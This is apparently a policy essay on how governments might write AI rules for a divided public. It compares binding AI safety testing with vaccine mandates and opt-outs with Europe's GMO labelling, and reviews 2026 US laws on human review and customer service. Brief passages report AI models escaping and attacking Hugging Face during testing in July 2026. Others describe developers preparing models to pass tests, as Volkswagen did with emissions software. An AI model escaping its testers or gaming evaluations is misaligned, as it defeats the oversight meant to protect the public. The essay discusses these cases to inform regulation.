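- A politician's name changes the answers. A pollster can tell a random half of respondents that a leading Democrat or Republican supports the rule. If support then drops sharply in the other party, the rule is vulnerable even when the current gap is small.
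- State legislatures divide by party on AI bills. Colorado went from a party-line vote to a mixed one within a year, so one vote proves little, but similar votes across several states would mean more.
- Academics disappear from hearings, and the remaining witnesses are business groups on one side and civil rights or consumer groups on the other.
- AI companies' campaign money goes mainly to one party, or the money for and against regulation lines up with the two parties.
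- Trust in the testing body rises in one party and falls in the other after a change of government.
- Supporters of one party keep using a model that has failed its tests while others stop. This sign would come late, but in the pandemic it was probably differences in behaviour that cost lives.

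## Deciding which safety rules must bind everyone

A binding rule is one that no person, firm or place may opt out of, and each new one gives its opponents something to organise against. A government with a divided public should therefore write few of them, and be able to explain why it cannot leave the matter to choice. The testing rule is an obvious candidate, but people in different places could safely settle many other AI questions in their own way.

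### Three questions for each measure

A planner can sort proposed measures by asking:

1. If one person, firm or place refuses to comply, does that endanger anyone else?
2. Can the people in danger protect themselves at a reasonable cost?
3. How many have to comply before the rule works?

The case for a binding rule is strongest when people who refuse to follow it endanger others who cannot protect themselves, and when a few refusals are enough to make the rule ineffective.

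Refusing a childhood vaccine can endanger other people, depending on the disease. Tetanus bacteria live in soil and enter the body through wounds. They don't spread between people, so a parent who refuses the tetanus vaccine puts only their own child at risk. The state may still want to protect that child, but it can't claim to be protecting the neighbours. Measles spreads through the air, so refusing the measles vaccine also endangers babies who are too young for it and people whose illnesses rule it out.

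The third question, whether a rule works when only most people follow it, is easy to forget. A speed limit makes the roads a good deal safer even if only four-fifths of drivers obey it, but measles outbreaks still spread when four-fifths of children are vaccinated.

A rule can require universal compliance and still impose burdens that outweigh the harm it prevents, so passing the test is not enough to justify it.

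### How much refusal measles allows

Epidemiologists start from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles they usually put it between 12 and 18. With an R0 of 15 and a share p of the population immune, each case infects 15 × (1 − p) others. An outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1, which happens when p is greater than

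1 − 1/R0 = 1 − 1/15 = 93.3%

This is the herd immunity threshold. Coverage has to be higher still, because the vaccine sometimes fails. Two doses of the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are about 97 percent protective, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). The coverage needed is therefore

93.3% / 0.97 = 96.2%

Outbreaks can grow if more than 3.8 percent of people are unvaccinated, for whatever reason. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) sets a slightly lower vaccination target of 95 percent, which would be enough for an R0 of nearly 13.

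American kindergartens are below both figures. Associated Press' *US school vaccination rates inch down yet again* (2026) reports that 92.4 percent of children who started kindergarten in 2025–26 had their required MMR shots. At that coverage, about 89.6 percent of them are immune, and each case among them would infect roughly 1.6 others. A record 4.2 percent were exempt from at least one vaccine.

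But 7.6 percent of kindergartners lacked the required shots, so at least 3.4 percent had neither all their shots nor an exemption. Abolishing exemptions would not help these children, whose parents may have missed an appointment or lost the paperwork. A government that blamed the whole shortfall on refusers would antagonize them and leave much of the shortfall unaddressed.

The formula also assumes that people mix at random. If every child in one school is vaccinated and 90 percent are in another of equal size, the average is 95 percent, exactly on target. Yet a case in the first school would infect about 0.5 others, and a case in the second would infect 1.9. Real refusal clusters in this way. In Idaho, 17.5 percent of kindergartners had an exemption, compared with fewer than 0.5 percent in Connecticut.

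### What happened when governments changed the exemptions

Britain made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853 and later allowed courts to fine the same parents repeatedly. Some parents went to prison, and in 1885 tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Leicester. In 1898, Parliament added a conscience clause, which let parents avoid the penalty if they satisfied magistrates that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child. Magistrates issued more than 200,000 certificates by the end of that year.

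Some magistrates were reluctant to believe any parent, so in 1907 Parliament let parents make a simple written declaration instead. Exemptions then rose much further. Compulsion ended in 1948.

Smallpox did not return as a mass killer, partly because towns had another defence. Leicester, where many parents refused the vaccine, relied on prompt reporting of cases, isolation in hospital and quarantine for contacts. Smallpox is also much less contagious than measles. Its R0 is about 5, so herd immunity requires 80 percent of people to be immune, and far more people can refuse the vaccine before that protection is lost. The conscience clause is therefore good evidence that a government can sometimes exempt people safely, but not that it always can.

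California, by contrast, abolished personal and religious belief exemptions from school vaccine requirements from 2016, after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014. The share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8 percent to 95.6 percent in a year, although part of the gain came from schools enforcing an older rule against admitting children with incomplete vaccinations.

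Medical exemptions remained, and more parents began to use them. The share of kindergartners with one rose from 0.2 percent to 0.7 percent in two years, and the geographer Paul Delamater and his colleagues found that the increase was largest where belief exemptions had been common. Local health officials complained of doctors who wrote exemptions for a fee. The 2015 law had worked on balance, but the legislature had to pass a second law in 2019 to close this loophole, giving the state power to review doctors who wrote many exemptions.

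Measles cases have since risen nationally. The United States had 2,289 in 2025. By mid-November 2026, it had 5,412 for the year and states had reported 10 deaths, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). On 17 November, PAHO confirmed that the country had lost its elimination status, held since 2000, because the same strain had circulated for at least 12 months. Many public health experts blame falling vaccination rates. MMR coverage among kindergartners had dropped by less than three percentage points since 2019–20.

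Meanwhile, Florida's governor and surgeon general began a campaign in September 2025 to make the state the first to drop school vaccine mandates. The campaign stalled in April 2026, when the Republican speaker of the state House refused to bring the issue to the floor (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). He said he was worried about children in school without vaccines "that have been working for decades".

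The state health department then proposed a narrower rule that would drop the school entry requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox and two vaccines against bacterial infections, but not measles (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). By October the department had also removed a proposed exemption for moral and ethical beliefs (Sexton, 2026, *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule*). The measles requirement remained in place even though the state's leaders had called mandates an attack on freedom.

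The federal government applied pressure too. On 10 August 2026, President Trump signed an order that, according to *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026), presses states to weaken their vaccine requirements. It threatens legal action against states that allow no religious exemption, which *Trump vaccine order takes aim at states that limit exemptions* (CLG News, 2026, reposted from Stateline) lists as California, Connecticut, Maine and New York.

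The courts have so far left such laws standing. Totenberg and Hopz (2026) report in *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* that on 3 December the US Supreme Court denied a Maine father's request to exempt his son from the state's vaccine requirements. Two of the nine justices would have granted the request, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court Rules Against Parent Challenging State Vaccine Laws On Religious Grounds* (2026).

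West Virginia's highest court has kept the state's compulsory vaccination law in force during a similar dispute. News and Sentinel's *W.Va. Supreme Court could hear oral arguments in compulsory vaccine lawsuit appeal* (2026) reports that the court wanted to hear arguments and let the governor intervene. Douglas's *Vaccine Cases Combined Before High Court* (2026) reports that the court has combined two cases about religious exemptions.

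A planner who writes a binding rule should expect years of argument in courts and legislatures over who may be exempt. It helps to define the grounds for exemption narrowly and to decide in advance who will check whether a claim meets them.

### Whether compulsion hardens resistance

Critics of mandates argue that compulsion turns hesitant people into committed opponents. Psychologists use the term reactance for people's tendency to want a freedom more when they feel that someone is taking it away. In a German experiment published in 2016 by Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm, participants made decisions about two fictitious vaccinations. Making the first compulsory angered people who already had a rather negative view of vaccines, and their uptake of the second, which was voluntary, was 39 percent lower. During the pandemic, the economist Katrin Schmelz found that Germans were less willing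 to accept measures such as vaccination if the government enforced them, especially Germans with little trust in public institutions.

Vaccine uptake has usually risen when governments have imposed mandates. Italy made ten childhood vaccines compulsory in 2017, and measles coverage among two-year-olds rose from 87 percent in 2016 to 93 percent in 2018. In Canada, Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues estimated that weekly first doses of COVID-19 vaccines rose by more than 60 percent after provinces announced that people would need proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants.

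Both sets of findings can be true because they measure different things. A mandate can raise uptake of the vaccine it covers while reducing goodwill towards the next request. Uptake figures would not measure that loss of goodwill, and experiments with fictitious vaccines may exaggerate it because participants face no real consequences for refusing. The party gap in COVID-19 deaths doesn't settle the question either, since mandates were only one of several things the parties disagreed about at the time.

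The objection is weaker for the testing rule than for vaccines, because the rule requires only a handful of companies to submit a product for inspection, whereas a vaccine mandate requires millions of parents to let somebody inject their children. If resistance hardens, it will mostly take the form of lobbying and campaign money. A rule that made every chatbot user prove their identity would be much closer to a vaccine mandate, and a planner should expect a similar reaction.

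### One exempt developer

People who refuse to use AI usually don't endanger others, unlike people who refuse vaccines. But they are still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a developer's model.

An invented example shows how much a single exemption could matter. Suppose six developers train the most capable models, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe while it follows the testing rule. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

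1 − 0.999⁶ = 0.6%

Now suppose that one developer wins an exemption, cuts corners and runs at 2 percent:

1 − (0.999⁵ × 0.98) = 2.5%

The total risk has roughly quadrupled. The risk over ten years would rise from about 6 percent to about 22 percent. The other five cannot make up for this by being more careful, because 2 percent a year would remain even if they eliminated their own risk.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and these only illustrate how the risks add up. Assuming that failures are independent hardly affects the result. If the same flaw tended to cause failures at several developers at once, the yearly total would still lie between 2 and 2.5 percent. The assumption that the other five developers' risks stay constant matters more. If they feared losing the race and relaxed their precautions until each had a 0.5 percent yearly risk of failure, the total would reach 4.4 percent.

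Exemptions are harder to grant in this example than for measles vaccination. A population can absorb a few percent of people who refuse the vaccine with almost no extra risk, as long as they are spread out. Here there is no safe margin, and what an exempt developer does matters more than how many developers are exempt.

A threshold differs from an exemption, though. If the rule covers only models above a certain capability, a small company making a meeting transcription tool falls outside it because its product could not cause this kind of harm. The example shows the danger of exempting a company because it is a national champion or a valued employer, even though its model is above the threshold.

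### Sorting five AI measures

The table applies the three questions to five measures that governments might consider.

| Measure | Whom refusal endangers | Whether they can protect themselves | How many must comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier testing | Anyone a dangerous model could reach | No | Every developer above the threshold | Binding |
| Incident reporting | Others who may run into the same fault | Only if they hear about it | Nearly all, including those with the worst incidents | Binding |
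| Security of model weights | Anyone whom thieves could attack with the model | Hardly, since nobody can recall the copies | Every developer of a dangerous model | Binding |
| Chatbots in public services | Hardly anyone, if an office declines to use one | Yes, where staff still answer questions | One office can decide alone | Local choice |
| AI in schools | Few people outside the school | Partly, through parents and school boards | One school can decide alone | Local choice |

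The case for incident reporting differs slightly from the case for testing, because each report is useful even if other companies don't report. A voluntary system could therefore survive some refusals, but it would tend to miss the most serious incidents, which companies have the most reason to hide. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

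Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A rule on securing weights has to address developers who plan to publish theirs, since it makes little sense to order a company to guard a file it will give away. A government could apply its testing rule most strictly to open releases, because the developer cannot take the model back if the tests missed something.

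The table leaves two measures to local choice, but parts of both should still bind everyone. A town that declines to put a chatbot on its website endangers nobody. However, a benefits office that replaces its staff with one can harm claimants who have no other office to go to, which is a reason to guarantee a human alternative. A teacher can decide whether pupils use AI to practise French, but the ban on AI in national examination halls has to cover every school. A pupil who secretly uses a chatbot in the exam lowers the relative standing of everyone who didn't, and the other pupils can do nothing about it.

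Leaving the rest to local choice also lets some schools adopt AI tutors while others refuse them. Researchers can then compare the results, and neither enthusiasts nor rejecters have to win a national argument first.

### Which binding rules people support

The seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg included an experiment on what kind of AI regulation people want. Respondents saw nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose the proposal they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected respondents' choices.

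People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. That effect was about four times as large as the effect of either of the other features, and people preferred safety in all three areas of use.

The 12 points are an average over all pairs, including the roughly 43 percent in which both proposals had the same aim. The figures imply that when only one proposal aimed at safety, people chose it about 60 percent of the time. That is a clear preference, but about 40 percent of the choices still went to innovation.

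Countries differed more about who should regulate than about why:

- The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.
- People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred rules from governments. Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.
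- Five of the seven publics preferred international rules. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national ones, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

The last result is awkward for frontier testing, because a national rule cannot bind a developer in another country, and the publics of the two leading AI powers are the least interested in international rules.

Left-right ideology did not affect which features people preferred. The researchers had predicted that people on the left would favor government regulation more, but they did not. But people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety.

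A German survey suggests that even people who dislike particular AI rules may accept the principle of regulation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and used a statistical model to estimate how different groups would respond. About 90 percent wanted legal requirements for AI, including 94 percent of left-wing voters and 88 percent of right-wing voters. Among people who thought the EU's rules too strict, 73 percent still wanted some legal requirements. Whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained almost none of the variation in support, but there was little variation to explain because about 90 percent agreed.

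These findings fit the autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll, in which Americans of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. They suggest that a binding safety rule can start with support from many enthusiasts and most rejecters. But neither study asked about testing frontier models before release, so they show support only for the general kind of rule.

### Why agreement in a survey may not survive a bill

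Each proposal in the survey experiment was three lines long and had no cost, sponsor or penalty for breaking it. Lundgren and Tallberg kept the proposals simple so that people could compare their features without thinking of a specific law. A real bill would have a cost, a sponsor and penalties, and its opponents would focus mainly on those.

The German results suggest that agreement is likely to break down over how strict the rules should be. Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that 32 percent of people thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, 49 percent thought they were appropriate and 11 percent thought they were too strict. But only about 23 percent had heard of the rules, so a campaign for or against them could easily have changed many respondents' answers.

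Gun control in the United States shows that a rule can be popular in polls and still lose a vote. National polls regularly find that more than 80 percent of Americans support background checks on all gun buyers. But when Maine held a referendum in 2016 on extending the checks to private sales, 52 percent voted against. Voters were deciding on a specific text, after hearing for months that it would make it a crime to lend a rifle to a friend.

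In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Several polls had found majority support for the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The dispute had moved from whether to regulate to where to set the threshold, and few voters have a view on that question.

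The people who settle such details may also have different priorities from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from this group.

A government can find out how fragile support for the testing rule is before introducing it. It could show a random half of a sample a one-line summary, and the other half the actual text with the rule's likely cost and the opponents' best argument. If support is 80 percent in the first group and 60 percent in the second, the rule is probably safe. If support in the second group is only 45 percent, the government should change the text or expect to lose.

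### Evasion by enthusiasts and refusal by rejecters

Evasion is harder to see than open refusal, and enthusiasts are best placed to evade the testing rule. A developer could train a model just below the threshold and improve it afterwards, or move the training to a country without the rule. It could also keep the model inside the company, where a rule that applies before release would never take effect. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested when they escaped. A rule that began at release would have come too late for that incident, so the testing rule should also cover testing and internal use.

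A developer might instead prepare the model for the test. Volkswagen did this with diesel engines, installing software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. About 11 million cars had the software when the deception came to light in 2015. Testers of AI models can make this harder by varying their tests, keeping some secret and checking models again after release.

California's experience with medical exemptions suggests that any remaining exemptions need close scrutiny. If the testing rule excuses models built for research or national security, developers will classify more of their work as research. Someone other than the developer should decide which models qualify and publish how many exemptions they grant and to whom.

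The testing rule itself requires nothing of rejecters, so they have little to refuse. Their refusal matters more for protective measures that depend on wide adoption. Suppose a water company refuses to install AI-based cyber defence because its managers or customers object to AI. If attackers then contaminate the supply, people who had no say in the decision will suffer, so the company cannot opt out of protecting itself. But it does not have to use AI. The government could require every water company to detect and stop a standard set of simulated attacks, and let each company choose how. Leicester's isolation hospitals similarly served the purpose of the smallpox law without requiring parents to accept the vaccine.

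### Binding people who reasonably disagree

Someone can accept the arithmetic and still object to the rule. Liberal philosophers have long argued that a government that coerces people owes them reasons they could accept. An enthusiast may believe that the annual risk from a careless developer is one in a million rather than 2 percent. Nobody can prove her wrong, because the catastrophe has never happened. Lundgren and Tallberg themselves describe the choice between safety and innovation as one on which reasonable people may disagree. In her view, the government has adopted the rejecters' guess and made her bear the consequences, perhaps a six-month wait for a medical model.

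The usual reply is that no option leaves everybody free. If the law lets each developer decide, the most confident developer's estimate determines how much risk everyone else bears, including people who think that estimate absurd. Since somebody's judgement will prevail either way, an elected legislature has a better claim to decide than the company that profits from the answer.

This reply is sound, but almost every activity imposes some risk on somebody, so a rejecter could use the same argument to demand a ban on all AI. Appealing to the severity of a catastrophe doesn't solve this problem, because if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any restriction.

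A planner can limit the argument by asking for evidence that the harm could happen. The escape in July 2026 is such evidence for models with strong hacking skills, but there is nothing comparable for a program that transcribes meetings. The rule's burden also matters, because testing only delays a model, while a ban takes it away from everyone, including people who would have benefited and were willing to accept the risk.

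Unlike vaccine mandates, testing can also produce evidence about what people disagree on, which is how dangerous the models are. Enthusiasts who think the danger is negligible should expect models to pass. If models keep passing, and independent experts agree that the tests are hard enough to catch a dangerous one, enthusiasts have a fair argument for raising the threshold. If models fail, there will be evidence to support the rejecters' fears.

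## Giving people labels, opt-outs and a human alternative

Where refusing AI endangers nobody else, the law does not have to decide whether enthusiasts or rejecters are right. One customer can ask a chatbot about her bill while the next talks to a person, as long as the company keeps staff to answer. An opt-out is a legal or practical way to avoid a technology without losing access to the service it supports. People also need labels, because they cannot decline AI if they do not know they are dealing with it.

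European governments have tried for nearly thirty years to let people avoid genetically modified food in this way. The arrangement has lasted, but people who had no say in it have borne some of the burden.

### Modified crops in Europe

In October 1998, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although no law required it. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Together they had enough votes to do so. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn.

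The new rules had come into force a month earlier. Food needs a label if modified material makes up more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient. Below that level, producers can leave the label off if the traces were accidental or unavoidable. The rules also cover highly refined soya oil, in which laboratories usually cannot find altered DNA. Inspectors therefore rely on paperwork. Each business tells the next one in the supply chain what it is selling and keeps the record for five years.

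The EU does not require labels on meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate genetically modified feed. It imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya a year, most of it modified and most of it for animals, so a shopper who avoids every labelled product may still rely on modified crops.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took Europe to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Three years later a panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay", and that nine bans in six European countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe, and the case did not cover the labelling rules. But the ruling was awkward for some governments, whose voters wanted bans but who did not have the evidence of danger that trade law required.

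A 2015 directive lets an EU country ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, as long as those reasons do not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. A government could also ask the seed company to leave its territory out of the approval, and the government needed no reason if the company did not object within 30 days. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, had asked for an exclusion.

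AI planners could separate safety from other reasons in the same way. A town that wants no chatbot in its library should be able to say that residents prefer librarians, without having to pretend the chatbot is dangerous.

The European Commission also hoped that governments with a ban at home would stop blocking approvals for everyone else, but they didn't. In 2017 governments again failed to reach the required majority, for or against, on three types of modified maize. European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize first approved in 1998, mainly in Spain and Portugal. Many opponents say modified food is wrong whatever its effects, which may partly explain why protecting their own fields did not satisfy them. A government that offers AI rejecters an opt-out should not count on them to stop objecting to other people's use.

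Wind and insects carry pollen between fields, which is a further problem for farmers who want to grow both kinds of crop. Germany puts the cost of keeping the crops apart on growers of modified crops. They must leave 150 metres between their maize and conventional maize, or 300 metres if the neighbour is organic, and must pay for contamination even if they kept that distance. In the United States, organic farmers, who don't use modified crops, generally plant the buffer strips and pay for the tests themselves.

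Like drifting pollen, AI can affect people who choose not to use it. If one person in a meeting uses an AI note-taker, it records everyone, including colleagues who want nothing to do with AI. A German-style rule would require the user to switch it off when somebody objects, while an American-style rule would leave the objector to avoid being recorded by skipping the meeting.

### The 2026 rules for gene-edited plants

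The EU has since narrowed the protection it gives refusers. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records the final vote, on 17 June 2026, for a regulation on plants made with methods such as gene editing. Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* explains that plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced need no risk assessment once regulators have verified their status, and countries may not ban them. Seed bags must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the older rules, including full labelling and the national right to ban cultivation.

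According to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, organic farmers may not use either kind, and the regulation will apply two years after it enters into force. Farm organisations welcomed the regulation, but the campaigning outlet Inf'OGM objects that it deregulates the vast majority of the new modified plants companies have announced.

Farmers will therefore know what they are planting, but shoppers who want to avoid gene-edited food will have to look for organic or voluntary "non-GMO" labels, and will probably have to pay more. GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* reports that the non-GMO industry expects those labels to become more important.

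### Who gained and who paid

European shoppers who reject modified food, and the organic farmers who supply them, gained most from the older rules, while shoppers willing to buy it lost out. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper by weight than the ordinary kind. It sold well at first, but by 1999 public feeling had turned and the chains had withdrawn it. European retailers have since stocked almost nothing that would need the label, even though the label was meant to give people a choice.

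Farmers who wanted to grow the crops also lost out, as did the companies that made them. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. American officials estimated that the halt cost about $300 million a year in lost maize exports.

Africa may have suffered some of the worst harm. In 2002, when a food crisis threatened more than two million Zambians, their government refused American aid that contained genetically modified maize. It feared that the maize might harm people's health and that Zambia might lose farm exports to Europe if farmers planted it. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes, spread through trade, aid and campaign groups, kept useful crops from African farmers. But South Africa had been growing modified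 maize since the late 1990s, so European rules did not force any African government to refuse it. Seed companies also had little to gain from developing crops for farmers who could barely pay.

When a large market refuses a technology, suppliers may drop a product that people elsewhere need, though those people never voted on the refusal. A government should consider this risk before it treats an AI opt-out as a purely domestic matter.

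### What happened when Vermont required a label

Critics say mandatory labels frighten people. Vermont provided a rare test of this claim in July 2016, when it became the first American state to require the words "produced with genetic engineering" on modified food. Within weeks, Congress overrode the law and ordered a national standard that let companies use a scannable code instead of words. By then, many products with Vermont's label had already reached the shops.

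Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared surveys taken in Vermont and the rest of the country between 2014 and 2017. More than 7,800 people rated their opposition to genetically modified food on a five-point scale. After the labels appeared in Vermont, opposition fell there and kept rising elsewhere. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition by about 19 percent relative to other states.

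The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont. Suppose average opposition had fallen from 3.0 to 2.8 in Vermont and risen from 3.0 to 3.3 elsewhere. The estimated effect would be

(2.8 − 3.0) − (3.3 − 3.0) = −0.5

In this invented case, more than half of the effect comes from the rise in opposition elsewhere. The calculation assumes that opposition in Vermont would have risen as much as it did elsewhere if there had been no labels. That is uncertain, because Vermont is a single state that had argued about the subject for years, and tempers might have cooled after the law passed anyway. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that labels cause alarm. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a simple label gives people a sense of control, which fits the finding that people dread risks they cannot control.

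Other research shows that labels can put people off the labelled product. In 2014, Marco Costanigro and Lusk found little evidence that labels made Americans more worried about genetically modified food in general. But people would pay more to avoid food labelled as containing modified ingredients than to get food labelled as free of them. A negative label seems to influence buyers more than a positive one, even when both give the same information.

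Disclosing the use of AI can greatly reduce sales of an individual product. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Purchases fell by about 80 percent when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people who admitted using AI were trusted less than people who did not mention it.

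These findings do not contradict the Vermont study, which measured opposition to a technology rather than reactions to one product. A customer may hang up on a labelled chatbot and feel calmer about AI because she could. But the Vermont result may not apply to AI, because shoppers who saw the label could buy a different product, whereas someone who learns that software rejected her loan application often has no alternative. Labelling the decision might then only remind her that she has no choice.

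Pollsters could find out by asking the same questions about AI in California and in other states before California's new right to human customer service takes effect on 1 January 2027, and again a year later.

### Labels for AI

Lawmakers have begun to require labels for AI content. A California law that takes effect on 2 August 2026 requires companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio those systems produce. The companies must also let users add a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users any origin data a file contains. The law does not cover text. Its approach resembles Europe's rules for soya oil, which require a record to follow the product because nobody can tell by examining the oil whether it came from genetically modified soya.

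The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the same August date for its own disclosure duties. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter duties for art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a human has reviewed it (a quick glance might be enough) and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require operators of conversational AI services to tell users that they are not talking to a human, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that New York passed a law in 2025 imposing a similar duty on advertisers that use synthetic performers. The law does not cover audio-only advertisements.

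None of these laws has a good equivalent of the 0.9 percent threshold. Readers learn very little from a label that treats a novelist who uses AI to check her commas the same as one who uses it to write the chapters. Labels could instead specify the task, for instance "written by AI" or "translated by AI".

### Rights to a human in California and Colorado

Knowing that a machine is involved does not help much if no person is available. Four American laws and sets of rules that start to apply in 2027 address this problem.

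| Rule | Applies from | Who must comply | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609, California | 1 January | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | A human customer service agent on request |
| SB 947, California | 1 July | Employers, including public ones | A human check before software-based discipline or dismissal |
| SB 26-189, Colorado | 1 January | Organisations that use software to influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters | Human review after a bad outcome |
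| Automated decision rules, California | 1 January | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | A way to opt out before the decision, or a human appeal after it |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) describes the problem behind the Right to Human Customer Service Act as "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. An early version of the bill would have required companies to provide a human within five minutes. Critics such as the Reason Foundation, in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), called that too rigid. CalChamber (2026), leading a business coalition, warned of higher costs, stressed employees and worse service.

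The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), is looser. During business hours, a company must make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total hold time under an hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

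The law's exclusions matter as much as its time limits, because they leave out many of the people with the most urgent reasons to want a human. The law covers only private businesses, so a benefits office could put every claimant through to a chatbot. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, appointments or bills. Services that offer a free option are also exempt, so the law doesn't help somebody locked out of a free email account.

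California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, limits how employers can use automated systems to make decisions about workers. Governor Newsom vetoed a different version in 2025 but signed this one on 30 September 2026, over objections from business groups that its definitions were too broad, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker in writing and describe the worker's data on request. Unions can waive these rules in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from algorithmic management. The act does not cover hiring or promotion decisions.

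Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one in May 2026. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an organisation must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But the organisation has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

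Colorado's attorney general has to clarify those terms by 1 January. The August draft, summarised by Byte Back (2026), would stop reviewers from using automated decision tools in the review and protect them from pressure by managers. It would also presume that review is commercially reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. The state revised the draft in October, but business groups still found the review requirements too prescriptive. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) pointed out in May.

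Colorado's law gives people a review but, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, no right to opt out. Only California's automated decision rules include a real opt-out, and a business can offer a human appeal instead. Someone who objects to any automated decision about her would consider the appeal a poor substitute, because it comes after the decision.

### Defaults, prices and waiting times

SB 947 requires its human check whether or not the worker asks for one. The other three sets of rules keep the automated process unless somebody objects, and in Colorado a person can object only after the decision. Such defaults strongly influence what people do. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 percent of participants agreed to become organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 percent stayed donors when they had to opt out. When participants had to choose without a default, 79 percent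 agreed.

Firm rejecters and enthusiasts will probably change a setting they dislike. The default matters more for the ambivalent middle, the largest group in several polls, because they may accept whatever they are given. A company that made AI the default could then report that hardly anyone had objected. Asking each person once, at first contact, would give a fairer picture of what they want and take little effort.

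Somebody also has to pay for the humans. Suppose that a conversation with a person costs a company $6, a chatbot conversation costs 50 cents, and one customer in five asks for a person. The company could charge those customers the difference of $5.50, or spread the cost over everyone:

0.2 × $5.50 = $1.10 per enquiry

Supporters of a charge can argue that refusers create the extra cost, while opponents can reply that companies chose to replace their staff and that a fee limits the opt-out to better-off people. California faced this problem with electricity meters that transmit data automatically. From 2012, customers of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric could keep an old meter for $75 upfront and $10 a month, or $10 upfront and $5 a month if they had low incomes. AB 1609 contains no rule on fees, and a similar discount would be easy to add.

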